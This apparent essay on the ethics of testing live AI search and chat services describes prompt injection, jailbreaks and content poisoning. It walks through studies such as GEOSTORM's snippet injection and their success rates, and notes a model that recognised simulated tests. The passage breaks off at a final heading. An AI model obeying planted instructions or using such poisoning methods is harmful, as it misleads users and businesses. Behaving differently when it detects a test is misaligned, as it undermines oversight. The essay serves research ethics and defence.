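# The ethics of attack research on live AI search and chat services

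## What a live test is and whom it can harm

Security researchers test AI search engines, chatbots and web agents (programs that open pages and fill in forms on a user's behalf) by attacking them. They send prompts meant to get past a model's refusals, publish misleading pages to see whether an AI answer repeats them, or run an agent on websites to see where it fails. Much of this work is done in a laboratory. A live test is an experiment on a service or website that real people are using at the time. It affects the provider, the company that runs the AI service, and can also affect bystanders, meaning anyone other than the researcher and the provider.

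### How the services work

A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of links for the reader to compare, while an AI search service compares and selects sources before the reader sees any. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence: the system rewrites the user's question into search queries, a web-search engine retrieves candidate pages, a ranking component scores those pages for relevance and credibility, and a language model writes an answer from the selected passages, with links to its sources.

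OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a biotech researcher who asks for news of cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT may send a search partner a short query about CCR8 drug development, look at the results, and then send narrower queries. OpenAI warns users that the citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu*, queries from business and university customers may go to Microsoft's Bing, without account details. So a test aimed at one company can pass through another that knows nothing about it. Deep research, a slower variant, takes many steps over several minutes and, according to OpenAI's *Search and deep research*, produces a long report instead of a quick answer.

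Researchers reach these services either through the public app or website or through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own program send prompts and collect replies under an account key, subject to the provider's terms. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) queried search engines through their official APIs, within the terms and rate limits. Liu and colleagues wanted the answers that ordinary consumers get, so they used automated browsers on the public interfaces.

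### Jailbreaks, injected instructions and optimised pages

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its provider has trained or told it to refuse, and the attacker is the person typing it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts text written as a command in a web page or file, and an AI system that reads it wrongly treats it as an instruction. For example, a hidden line on a shop's page might tell any visiting assistant to recommend the shop. Hidden text addressed to AI systems is already on public web pages, and *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected examples from GitHub, the code-sharing site. Official classifications include both attacks. The OECD's summary of a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST lists direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse violations and the security of AI agents.

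Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or placing web content so that AI answers cite or repeat it. It needs no hidden commands, and the posts in Liu and colleagues' experiments looked like ordinary evidence. The technique is also sold commercially. They paid a vendor $14 and got 13 public posts about a research topic that did not exist. GEO overlaps with ordinary marketing, so it is harder to recognise as an attack than the other two.

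### Five settings and one invented restaurant

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI service will recommend a restaurant based on a single enthusiastic review. They invent a restaurant in Leeds called Quillfeather's, known for its smoked-pear soup, and check that no real business has the name. Because the name occurs nowhere else, it also works as a marker. If an AI answer mentions Quillfeather's, the researchers know the mention came from their review. They could run this study in five settings, each of which could affect more people than the one before.

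**An offline copy.** The researchers save some pages about Leeds restaurants, add their fake review to the folder, and write a small program that imitates a search engine. A model they control reads the results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) used this method, with a mock search interface and attack documents that existed only as inert files. This exposes the researchers to whatever the model writes, but nobody in Leeds can come across the review. Publication can still do harm later, because a paper about fooling search agents can also help people who want to fool them. The study therefore released its code and summary results openly but offered the full attack documents only to applicants who agreed not to deploy them.

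**A real agent with altered text.** In this kind of test, a working agent searches the real web for a place to have dinner in Leeds, and a script on the researchers' machine adds a paragraph about Quillfeather's to the pages as they arrive. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) used this method to imitate an edited Wikipedia article or a planted Reddit comment without posting either, so no user was misled and no search index or web archive picked up the false text. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the test also affects the provider, which supplies the computing and may have to work out whether the odd traffic is an attack. The sites the agent visits get some extra page loads.

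**The researchers' own page.** Quillfeather's gets a website at an address the researchers own, and a live service reads it. A stranger who asks for soup in Leeds can then be sent to a restaurant that does not exist, and real restaurants compete with it for the few places in the answer. People can also land on the page directly. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of how AI services fetch and reuse web pages, found unrelated visitors in the logs of its public test sites and restricted its analysis to requests that carried its tags. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, self-hosted pages went uncited for a week even after 40 posts. This suggests a lower risk to the public, but it also means that a test showing no effect on the researchers' own site may tell them little about more prominent sites.

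**A site that others run.** The researchers post their review on a local forum. This can harm the forum's owner, the moderators who have to deal with the post, and readers who trust the forum because its posts usually come from people who have eaten at the places they describe. It is also much more effective than posting on a site of their own. When Liu and colleagues posted about an invented concept on platforms that AI services already cited often, eight of the ten services they tested cited the material within seven days. Even if the forum lets the researchers delete their post, they cannot delete what other people wrote after reading it.

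**Action on real people or systems.** Finally, the researchers ask an agent to book a table at Quillfeather's. ChatGPT can already find reservations through OpenTable, Resy and Yelp and, with the user's permission, pass on a name and email address. Because Quillfeather's is not real, the agent might book a real restaurant with a similar name. The owner, who may never have used an AI service, would then hold a table for guests who never come. Researchers have acted on real people deliberately, as in an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview that concealed from members that a language model was writing to them. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) counts that experiment among its field's ethical failures. Researchers have also affected real systems by accident, as when AI evaluations reached them in 2026.

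This order reflects only reach, not the severity of harm. A post about a made-up soup on a public forum may well do less damage than false advice about drug doses on a researcher's own site. Jailbreaks are also harder to place in the order than planted pages. A researcher who sends a jailbreak prompt to a commercial chatbot from her own account affects the provider and herself, so the test is roughly level with the second setting. It moves up if she publishes the output, if the output concerns a real person, or if the model has tools and does the forbidden thing instead of describing it.

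### The parties and the harms

| Party | What can go wrong | First within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | They read distressing material, lose their accounts or face legal claims | Offline copy |
| Provider | It bears costs, chases false alarms and takes the blame for answers the researchers induced | Real agent with altered text |
| Users of the service | They act on a false answer and lose time, money or, with medical questions, their health | Researchers' own page |
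| Site owners and moderators | They spend hours on test posts, and readers trust the site less | Site that others run |
| People and businesses named in outputs | An answer defames them, exposes private details or sends customers elsewhere | Any setting, once outputs leave the laboratory |

Researchers come first in the table because they see the output first. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025), a survey of jailbreak research, lists hate speech, privacy violations, misinformation and child sexual abuse material among the things a successful jailbreak can produce. *SoK* (2026), a later review, ran its experiments only in isolated or simulated environments, but its ethics statement still has a separate heading for researchers' wellbeing.

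Harm can come from doing the research or from publishing it. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and colleagues, 2026) reports this distinction from interviews with twenty computer-security researchers about ethics. Precautions against one kind of harm do little to prevent the other. The GitHub study of hidden instructions ran none of the instructions against a live system and contacted no agents. Its researchers still had to consider that naming the targeted projects could draw attackers to them, and they removed usernames and credentials from what they released. They published the attack texts themselves so that developers could test against real attacks.

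### Belmont and Menlo

The usual framework for weighing such harms comes from medicine. A US national commission wrote the Belmont Report (1979) for biomedical and behavioural research on human beings. It sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves, and protecting those who are less able to; informed consent follows from it. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximising a study's benefits and minimising its possible harms. Justice concerns who carries the burdens of research and who gets the benefits.

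*The Menlo Report* (2012), written by a group of computer scientists, lawyers and officials with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security, applied these principles to research on computers and networks and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. It also takes in more people than the US federal rules on human subjects, which cover living individuals about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. If someone asks a chatbot about dinner in Leeds and it recommends Quillfeather's, the researchers obtain no data about her and never learn that she exists. On a literal reading of the federal rules she is not a subject, and an ethics board might conclude that it has nothing to review. Menlo also covers her, because its standard is whether the research could harm people, whether or not they are its subjects.

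Under the principle of respect for persons, researchers running a live test should get participants' consent and consider people who are "not targets of research yet are impacted". The Menlo Report allows that a platform may sometimes consent on its customers' behalf when asking each of them is impractical. That could cover a chatbot's users, but it is hard to see how it could cover readers of a forum that the chatbot's provider does not run.

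Under the principle of beneficence, the researchers should consider each party, reduce what could go wrong for it, and prepare for mishaps, for instance by listing whom to notify. The Menlo Report also tells reviewers to judge risks against those people already meet in ordinary use of technology. This comparison favors the researchers, because the web is full of fake restaurant reviews and theirs adds one. But it is a weak justification by itself, because it would excuse anything that spammers already do. The study still has to produce knowledge that justifies adding another fake review.

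The principle of justice rules out choosing targets for convenience. A small forum with only two volunteer moderators is an easy place to plant a review, but a large provider may gain far more from the findings than the forum does. Under the principle of respect for law and public interest, researchers should find out which laws, contracts and usage policies apply, be open about their methods and results, and answer for what they did. The Menlo Report allows for cases in which the law conflicts with itself or with the public interest, but researchers who rely on this need a defensible reason and must accept the consequences.

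Critics have long complained that the Menlo Report's guidance is too weak. EPIC (2012), a US privacy organisation, responded to the draft by urging Homeland Security to follow federal privacy law, arguing that non-binding principles are unenforceable and give individuals few rights. Hantke and colleagues found that none of the four leading security conferences mentioned Menlo in their calls for papers before 2022, although three cited it by 2025. Their interviewees thought it not very "actionable". *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) objects that the principles identify the relevant considerations without settling conflicts between them. Quillfeather's raises such a conflict. A banner reading "this restaurant is not real" respects the visitor but might ruin the measurement, since the AI service can read it too. Menlo's companion volume, Dittrich, Kenneally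 and Bailey's *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, tries to help by working through real and invented cases. Principles are better at showing researchers whom they have overlooked than at settling hard cases, and the Belmont Report acknowledged in 1979 that they do not resolve every case beyond dispute.

### Two recent arguments about language models

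In *LLMs beyond the lab*, a philosophical paper from Delft University of Technology, Mollen (2025) argues that some knowledge about language models can be gained only outside the laboratory. Benchmarks test the abilities their designers thought of, under conditions that may not resemble real use, and they may not measure what they are meant to. A "fairness" score, for example, may not capture fairness. Forecasts are partly speculation. Mollen argues that both problems are worse for language models because nobody can fully inspect how the models work and because larger models may behave in ways that smaller ones gave no sign of. He grants that researchers dispute whether larger models really do this, but says that it is hard to know the full range of what a model can do either way.

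Mollen then weighs this value against the costs. In an open environment, researchers may be unable to tell who was harmed, and so unable to remedy the harm. People may not know they are part of a study, or may have no practical way to avoid one in their workplace or a government office. Companies increasingly decide which questions get studied, and risky trials may move to places with weak oversight. The rules are also uneven. University scientists generally have to meet research-ethics requirements, while companies and public bodies running similar trials often do not, so a joint project can assign the ethically awkward part to whichever partner has the fewest obligations. Mollen proposes both binding regulation and moral education. Regulation creates a checkpoint but can encourage box-ticking, and education depends on people being willing to learn.

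Mollen writes about real-world research in general, such as schools trying out a chatbot for lesson plans, and the case for it only partly applies to attack research. The point about knowledge applies well enough, since whether a planted page reaches an AI answer depends on crawling and ranking systems that outsiders cannot inspect. Mollen also takes from the philosopher Ibo van de Poel the argument that small, closely watched trials cause smaller harms, which researchers can catch and correct early. This argument applies poorly to attack research because it assumes the trial stays small. A school can end its pilot, but if others have copied a forum post, the copies can stay online after the study ends. Mollen himself doubts that researchers can correct the harms, because people who only rent access to a model cannot repair it.

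Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, reviewed 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that includes language models. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 papers, and none of the 80 reported coordinated disclosure, the practice of telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. The lack of disclosure is less serious than it looks, because most of the work concerned openly available models, many of them old, where it is unclear whom to tell. The sample came from searches for terms such as "backdoor" and "inversion", so it provides little direct evidence about live tests on commercial chatbots.

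Lent and colleagues propose "white hat NLP". In computer security, a white hat hacker tests systems with permission and works with the owner to fix them, a black hat is a criminal, and a gray hat breaks in without permission but means well. Lent and colleagues think much of their field is gray hat, because its researchers have no mandate from the organisations whose models they attack and rely on their own moral compass. White hat work would deliberately follow the established norms of both security and NLP. Security researchers generally expect to need explicit consent to test infrastructure that belongs to someone else, but generally not to test software running on their own machines, even where a licence forbids it. By that standard, researchers need no permission to use the offline copy of Quillfeather's, but they do need it for a test that runs on a provider's servers or posts to someone's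 forum.

Lent and colleagues also recommend contacting affected companies 60 to 90 days before publication, and thinking about harm while designing the study instead of in a statement at the end. They want researchers to consider both the harm of running a study and the harm of not running it. The harm of not running a study is close to nothing if the subject is restaurant tips, but could be large if it is false medical advice in AI answers.

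## Whether a live test is needed or a simulation will do

A researcher who wants to post a review of Quillfeather's on a real forum should be able to say why a copy of the forum on her own laptop would not do. Written out in full, the case for going live has four premises:

1. The question is about the deployed service, the product people actually use, and not only about the language model inside it.
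2. No closed set-up, meaning one in which nothing false reaches the public, can answer the question.
3. The expected benefit of the answer outweighs the expected harm to bystanders.
4. Of the live tests that could answer the question, the researchers have chosen the least exposing.

If all four hold, the test has a good claim to be necessary. Consent or a contract may still rule it out.

### Questions about the deployed service

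There is good evidence for premise 1, because the chatbot people use can differ a lot from the model researchers access through an API. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put 117 real shopping questions to the public ChatGPT and Gemini websites and, a fraction of a second after each answer, to the same companies' APIs. On average, only 12.0% of the web domains shown as sources by either the ChatGPT website or its API were shown by both. For Gemini, the figure was 14.8%. Some of that gap may be ordinary variation between runs, and the researchers could not confirm that the ChatGPT website was running the model they had chosen in the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tested seven systems from three providers and reached the conclusion in its title, though its matches between product and API model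 were also only approximate.

The deployed service keeps changing, which is a problem for premise 1. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that companies make many updates silently, so even a named model can change without notice. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* reports that in mid-October 2026, halfway through the study's measurements, Anthropic's service began fetching fresh copies of test pages marked "do not store". A researcher who exposes the public to a false page to study ChatGPT may get results that apply only to the version running that week.

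How much this matters depends on the finding. Liu and colleagues expect their exact percentages to change, but they treat the concentration of citations on a few easily edited sites as a lasting feature of AI search. A live test is easier to defend if it looks for something lasting. Studying a deployed service also may not require an attack. The shopping study asked the live websites many questions but planted no content.

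### How GEOSTORM alters what an agent reads

Premise 2 is harder to defend. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech, examines whether somebody could steer AI-written research reports by adding a comment to a page such as a Reddit thread. The researchers considered posting such comments unethical, so they added the text locally.

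They used three openly available deep-research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, which searched Google through a commercial API and wrote their reports with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The researchers' framework, GEOSTORM, sits between the agent and the search API:

1. The agent sends its query, and Google returns real results.
2. GEOSTORM checks the results for a target page that the researchers chose in advance.
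3. If the page is there, GEOSTORM adds about 13 words to its snippet, the short text that accompanies a search result. If not, it changes nothing.
4. The agent reads the results and carries on as usual.

In one run, the added words praised Sol Azteca, an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin. Co-STORM's report recommended the restaurant and cited the Reddit thread, although the thread itself never mentioned it.

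The researchers generated 4,334 questions on 199 topics and randomly drew 11 groups containing 176 questions. The groups included cancelling a Comcast subscription, antivirus software and dating apps. They first ran the agents without interference. Pages from sites where users write the content made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved, and they often retrieved the same pages. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 product-comparison questions. For each agent and topic, the researchers then altered the user-written page it retrieved most often.

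| Agent | Altered page retrieved | Report cited it | Report named the invented entity | Named it, given that the page was retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

According to the abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the planted text. But those figures come from the last column, which measures mentions, not citations, and counts only runs in which the page came up.

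Altering three pages instead of one raised the share of reports naming the invented entity to between 33% and 46%. In another test, the agents read whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The added words made up at most 4% of the retrieved text, but 18–31% of reports still named the entity. The researchers also ran Co-STORM on 460 questions about medical supplements, adapted from online communities, a test that would be hard to defend on a live service. The invented compound they were promoting appeared in 46 reports, or 10%.

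### Exposure and uptake

The Cornell study separates two things that a single success rate would mix together. Let E be the event that the search returns the altered page with its added text, and M the event that the report mentions the invented entity. Then

Pr[M] = Pr[E] × Pr[M | E]

In general, the calculation would include another term for reports that mention the entity when the agent hasn't seen the page. That term is zero here because the researchers invented the names, and no report mentioned one unless the agent had received the altered text. For Co-STORM, the altered page came up in about 61% of runs, and about half of those runs led to a mention, so the overall mention rate was 0.606 × 0.506 ≈ 30.7%.

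Exposure, Pr[E], depends on the search engine and the site that hosts the comment, while uptake, Pr[M | E], depends on the agent and its model. GEOSTORM measures uptake directly for the agents it runs. Its exposure figures rest on more assumptions: that the comment is still on the page, that Google has indexed the page again since the comment appeared, and, in the main test, that Google picks the new words for its snippet. On a live site, moderators may delete the comment within the hour. If deletions and slow indexing cut exposure from 60.6% to 6% and uptake stayed the same, only about 3% of reports would mention the entity (0.06 × 0.506 ≈ 0.03). The simulation cannot show whether 3% or 30.7% is closer to the real rate. Liu and colleagues, who posted on live sites and later deleted their posts, could measure part of this. The services that cited the posts took between one day and more than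 five days to do so.

The design also leaves out the best-known products, OpenAI's and Google's deep-research services, because they run their searches on their own servers, where an outsider can't insert GEOSTORM. The Cornell researchers instead gave both services the same 176 questions without any attack and counted the citations. User-written pages made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (three out of 748). These counts are a lower bound, since a service can read a page without citing it, but they suggest that Gemini is more open to this kind of attack than OpenAI's product. The researchers got this evidence without putting anything false online.

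### Fixing the search results

Another approach is to skip exposure and study uptake alone. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, from June 2026, assumes that the attacker has already got a page into the search results, which sets Pr[E] to 1. Its mock search API served saved Google results with attack documents swapped into the top one or three places. The 44 questions covered health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the answer endorsed the attacker's product rather than just mentioning it.

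Success rates across 13 models ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, so Cornell's uptake figures, which all come from agents running on one old, small model, may not hold for a current commercial product. The Cornell researchers also warn that their rates do not predict what would happen on the real web.

For some questions, a mock API is better than a live test. On Gemini 3 Flash, increasing the number of apparently independent sources from one to three raised one attack's success rate from 39% to 77%, while repeating a single source made almost no difference. Researchers could hardly run that comparison on the live web, because they cannot control which of their pages a search engine returns.

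In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) put one unreliable page, written by a language model, among authentic search results. They ran 300 test cases on 17 models. They decided against testing agents by manipulating real search rankings because that could harm ordinary users of the same search engine. They accept that their simulation still differs from reality.

Their results also support premise 1. With GPT-4.1-mini, the attack worked in 90.5% of trials when the program simply passed its search results to the model, but in 57.4% when the model worked inside a deep-research agent, a difference that testing the model alone would not have shown.

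Dong and colleagues left out commercial search agents because they could not access their internal search tools, but they note that the companies' own testers could use the method. This is a serious problem for premise 2, because "No closed set-up can answer this" often means only that no outsider's set-up can. A provider could add the false text inside its own system, on a test account, and no customer would see it. Outside researchers can reply that the provider may never run the test or may keep the result to itself, but that reply is fair only after they have asked the provider to run it. If the provider refuses or does not answer, the case for a live test gets stronger.

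### Do simulated results hold on live services?

Two studies from 2026 tested text in a closed setting and then on commercial products. One of them, *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, took pages that ChatGPT had retrieved but not cited, rewrote them using a simulated search engine, and published the new versions at public web addresses. Across 160 queries, ChatGPT cited 48% of the rewritten pages and 39% of the originals. The improvement in citations therefore carried over to the live product, but other measures of how prominently the answers used the pages did not improve consistently.

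Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published product pages for 80 fictional brands. Each brand had six versions of one product, an original and five rewritten with different GEO techniques. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok ranked the six from the live pages, and five models without web access ranked them from the text alone. One technique, called CORE, came first most often on all three live services and on four of the five text-only models. A researcher who only wanted to know which technique worked best would have got the right answer offline. (CORE had an advantage, since Kong and colleagues had tuned some of its texts using ChatGPT's own rankings.)

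The results for individual brands were much less consistent. Kong and colleagues compared rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. Between text-only models and live services, it ranged from 0.50 down to −0.31. The negative figure came from Claude, and the study included no live Claude service, so it may only show that Claude ranks brands differently from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The highest figure, between offline DeepSeek and live ChatGPT, was about the same as those between different live services, which ranged from 0.32 to 0.48. But repeating the same live test gave 0.85. Live services therefore rank brands fairly consistently, and the text-only models largely failed to reproduce those rankings, so a live test is needed to learn which product ChatGPT will recommend for a particular query.

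Neither study measured exposure on the open web. The researchers gave the services the pages' addresses, so they did not learn whether the services would have found the pages on their own. Both studies tested live services but measured only uptake, the part that simulations handle best. A live test can add the most by measuring exposure, but that means leaving a false page where strangers can find it.

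Simulation has another limit, which is that a model may notice its surroundings are fake and behave differently. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, a follow-up by the UK's AI Security Institute to an incident in its own tests. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of one part of their analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. In those experiments, another program made up every response from the outside world. GEOSTORM passes on real search results with one sentence added, which gives a model much less to notice. The problem is probably smaller for search studies than for tests of agents that act, and researchers can reduce it by keeping as much of the environment real as they safely can.

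### What the live test adds

The benefit in premise 3 is easy to overstate. If a simulation has already shown that one comment can steer a report, the benefit of a live test is only what it adds to that finding.

Repeating the Cornell experiment with real Reddit comments is worth much more if there is a serious possibility that the mention rate would be zero. If the repeat found a rate of 5% instead of 30.7%, the new figure would change little, since a provider with millions of people asking questions would want a defence in either case. A rate of zero might mean that moderators already catch such comments, and the provider could spend its effort elsewhere.

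Companies may well ignore simulated attacks and pay attention when someone fools their actual product, and persuading a company to fix a flaw is a real benefit of live testing. But one harmless demonstration may be enough for that, and the benefit would not justify hundreds of posts to estimate a success rate. The researcher is also badly placed to weigh the benefits and risks alone, because she gets a paper out of the test while the risk falls on people who have never heard of it.

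### The least exposing version

Premise 4 can conflict with premise 2, because a test that exposes fewer people often answers a different question. For example, if AI services ignore a page on the researchers' own site, the researchers can argue that they have to move the test to a forum. Followed mechanically, this reasoning would justify a riskier test whenever a safe one was uninformative. Sometimes even the least exposing test that would answer the question is too harmful, and then the researchers should change the question or drop it.

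*Fetch, Read, Reuse* left ads out of its tests, although studying how AI services handle ads on a page was a natural next step. The study had found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of fetched pages and reuse them to answer other people's questions, so a test ad could have turned up in a stranger's answer. The pages it did use contained plain text and random codes, which would be of little interest to anyone else. The finding is a problem for anyone who relies on premise 4, because a page that a service fetches only at the researcher's request can still reach other users. Researchers may not know how much a test design exposes other people until someone has measured it.

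### A test for a proposed study

Before running a live test, a researcher can write down the one claim it would let her publish that no closed test could support. For Quillfeather's, that might be "A new review on a Leeds forum reached ChatGPT's answers within four days." She can then ask four questions about the claim and run the live test only if the claim passes all four.

1. **Who would act differently if the answer were different?** She should be able to name the person and the decision. If a provider would do the same after four days as after forty, she can stop here.
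2. **Could she find out by watching?** Real restaurants open in Leeds, and people review them. She can pick one with an unusual name and check each day whether ChatGPT has started to mention it.
3. **Could someone else find out in a closed system?** The provider may be able to run the test internally, and the forum's moderators may know how many fake reviews they catch. She should ask both and keep a record of what they say.
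4. **What is still unknown, and what is the smallest test that would settle it?** The live test should cover only that part. If even the smallest version could cost a stranger more than a few wasted minutes, she needs a much better answer to question 1.

The Quillfeather study probably fails at question 2, since genuine reviews would show how quickly forum posts reach ChatGPT. They would not show whether a fake review survives moderation, but the moderators may be able to tell the researcher that. The page-sharing experiment in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* does better on this question. Some publishers charge per fetch, so they need to know whether one fetch can serve many users. People outside the companies can observe this only by setting up their own page and checking its access log. If the companies would not say whether it happens, a page of random codes was about the smallest test possible.

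## Controlled test domains and invented targets

When a study does need a live page, the researchers can put it on a controlled test domain, a web address that they own and can restrict, monitor and take down. Because they own the site, no forum moderator has to deal with the Quillfeather's review, and the researchers can delete it without anyone's permission. They can restrict access to keep out people who have no part in the test. The server logs every request, so they can see when a stranger has visited. One person should be able to take the page down within a few minutes, and the researchers should choose that person beforehand.

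A test page should describe an invented subject, such as a fictional restaurant, so that its false claims are not about a real one. Its payload, meaning whatever the page tries to get an AI service or a reader to do, should be harmless even if it works. Recommending the fictional restaurant's smoked-pear soup is harmless, but false advice about drug doses could injure someone who follows it.

### Three studies that built their own sites

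In 2023, Google and Microsoft were only beginning to add chatbots to search. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) studied whether text that looks normal on screen but contains unusual characters could mislead a search engine. They tested a private copy of Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine, loaded with all of Simple Wikipedia, an encyclopedia in basic English. They could not load pages directly into Google or Bing, so they put 100 of the articles on their own server, each in eight versions, and asked both companies to index the site. They then used the companies' APIs to search only that site.

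Visitors to Boucher and colleagues' test site would have read real encyclopedia articles with, at worst, some stray characters. The paper's ethics section covers notifying the companies and paying for the APIs but does not discuss visitors, an omission that matters less here than it would for fake medical pages. The time needed to get the pages indexed was a bigger problem. Boucher and colleagues needed site maps, crawl requests and a friendlier domain name before the search engines indexed enough of the pages, and after a year of trying, some were still missing from Google. A search test can therefore require keeping a site public for months, even if the queries take only hours.

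For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) put 50 dummy pages on their lab's own domain. The pages advertised invented cameras, books and news outlets, and some contained hidden instructions to AI systems. The researchers then asked Bing and Perplexity to compare these products with each other or with real ones. In one experiment, hidden instructions raised the rate at which Bing recommended an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands. The researchers reported the problem in March 2024 and Microsoft changed Bing in response, so these figures are out of date.

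The researchers' pages ranked low and came up only when someone searched the lab's domain, which protected the public. The public pages also featured only invented products, but this did not fully protect real ones. The paper's appendix includes a sample of hidden text that described other cameras as threatening to the user. The sample is listed for a group of experiments that included comparisons with real brands. It named no brand, and only the researchers' own questions put fake and real cameras side by side, but the same wording would have disparaged real products if it had been on a page that ordinary searches could find.

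In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe two case studies on Perplexity, one on fake technical documentation and one on phishing, in which a site poses as somebody else's. For the first, they built a site for an invented cryptocurrency platform called V50TAIS, with sample code for programmers. For the second, they built an "official" site about an invented species at a .com address and, about three weeks later, launched an imitation at the matching .org address that claimed to be the official one. All eight language models they tried on Perplexity repeated the sample code and identified the imitation as the official site.

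Luo and colleagues describe more safeguards than the two earlier studies. They checked the invented names before building anything, put a warning on every page, and kept the sites low in search rankings. The sample code was the riskiest part, because it had users send a secret key to an address on the researchers' domain. No program there received the key, so the payload is harmless only as long as the researchers keep the domain. If they let the registration lapse, someone else can buy the domain and collect keys from anyone who still has a copy of the code.

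### Addresses that lead nowhere

A reserved domain name removes that risk. *Reserved Top Level DNS Names* (Eastlake and Panitz, 1999), part of the Internet Engineering Task Force's technical standards for the internet, sets aside four endings that nobody can register. Programmers use .test to try out code that looks up domain names, and .example in documentation. The ending .localhost points a computer back to itself, and .invalid is for addresses that should obviously not work. The document also reserves example.com, example.net and example.org. These need more care because example.com loads a real page, so a program that contacts it sends traffic outside the test environment.

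In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that corrupt the memory and settings of an AI agent running on its user's own machine. Where an attack text needed a destination, they used an address under the reserved .invalid domain, so an agent that obeyed and tried to connect would reach nothing. The attacks left inert markers instead of malware, and every trial ran in an isolated workspace on synthetic or public data.

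A dead address is useful even inside an isolated workspace because isolation can fail. Eastlake and Panitz warned in 1999 that test software can escape and end up running against the real internet. If that happens, a reserved name still works as a safeguard.

Reserved names can fail too. An address ending in .test leads nowhere, but test.com is an ordinary domain with an owner, and a researcher or a model can easily write one in place of the other. Reserved names can also fail on private networks. Cheshire and Krochmal explain in *Special-Use Domain Names* that ICANN, which oversees public domain names, has no say over how people set up their own networks, so a name that must never work needs a rule that covers those networks too. Even such a rule may be weak. A mailing-list post titled *rfc6761 compliance* points out that the rule for .invalid uses only "should" when it tells intermediate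 servers to reject such names at once, while the rule for another special ending uses "must". Researchers can find out whether their chosen address resolves by looking it up on the test machine before the first run.

An agent may also recognise a .invalid address, which Eastlake and Panitz intended to look wrong at a glance, and conclude that it is in a test. Researchers can avoid this by using an ordinary-looking address on a domain they own, but they then have to keep paying for the domain.

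### Keeping strangers off the page

Reserved names cannot host the Quillfeather's review itself, because search engines cannot fetch pages from an address that does not exist. The review must be on an ordinary domain, which strangers can also visit.

The usual tools for keeping a page out of search are a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) should skip, and a noindex tag, which marks a page that search engines should not list. Both are requests that a crawler can ignore. The robots.txt file can also stop the noindex tag from working, because a crawler that follows the file never opens the page and so never reads the tag. The search engine may then still list the bare address if another site links to it.

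Both tools also make it impossible to test search, since a page missing from the index cannot appear in the results. They suit studies in which the researchers give the AI service the page's address. A long random string in that address also helps keep strangers out because nobody will guess it, although anyone who gets the link can open the page or share it.

Search tests usually rely on unusual queries instead. Hardly anyone will type V50TAIS by accident, so only the researchers should ever see an answer about it. But AI services can match pages by meaning as well as by exact words, so a page about smoked-pear soup might come up when a stranger asks for unusual soups in Leeds. Nestaas et al. and Luo et al. both relied on low rankings to prevent this, but rankings change. For better evidence, researchers could ask the service a few ordinary questions about Leeds restaurants each day and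 take the page down if Quillfeather's appears in an answer.

Another safeguard is to put the page online only during a run. This works well for browser agents, which read the page a user has open and don't need a search engine to find it. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested four such agents. According to their ethics statement, they host the test page themselves, list only fictitious operators on it, and keep it offline. They also replaced real names and places in the text they quote with placeholders, and are withholding the full attack texts until a disclosure embargo ends. A two-hour window is far too short for a search test, as Boucher and colleagues' year of waiting shows.

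Finally, researchers can tell visitors that the page is fake. Luo and colleagues put their warning in an image, which sighted visitors see at once but text-only systems miss. A blind visitor's screen reader may also miss it, while a model that can interpret images may detect it. More importantly, the warning appears only on the page, so if an AI answer recommends Quillfeather's to someone in Leeds, she can read the recommendation without seeing the warning.

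A plain-text notice is more honest, and it may interfere with the test less than researchers fear. If the AI service repeats the claim even though the page includes the notice "this restaurant is not real", the finding is stronger than it would be without the notice. Only a negative result is ambiguous, because the notice may have led the service to reject the page. In that case, researchers can compare the page with and without the notice in an offline copy, where the public will not see either version.

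### Estimating who will see it

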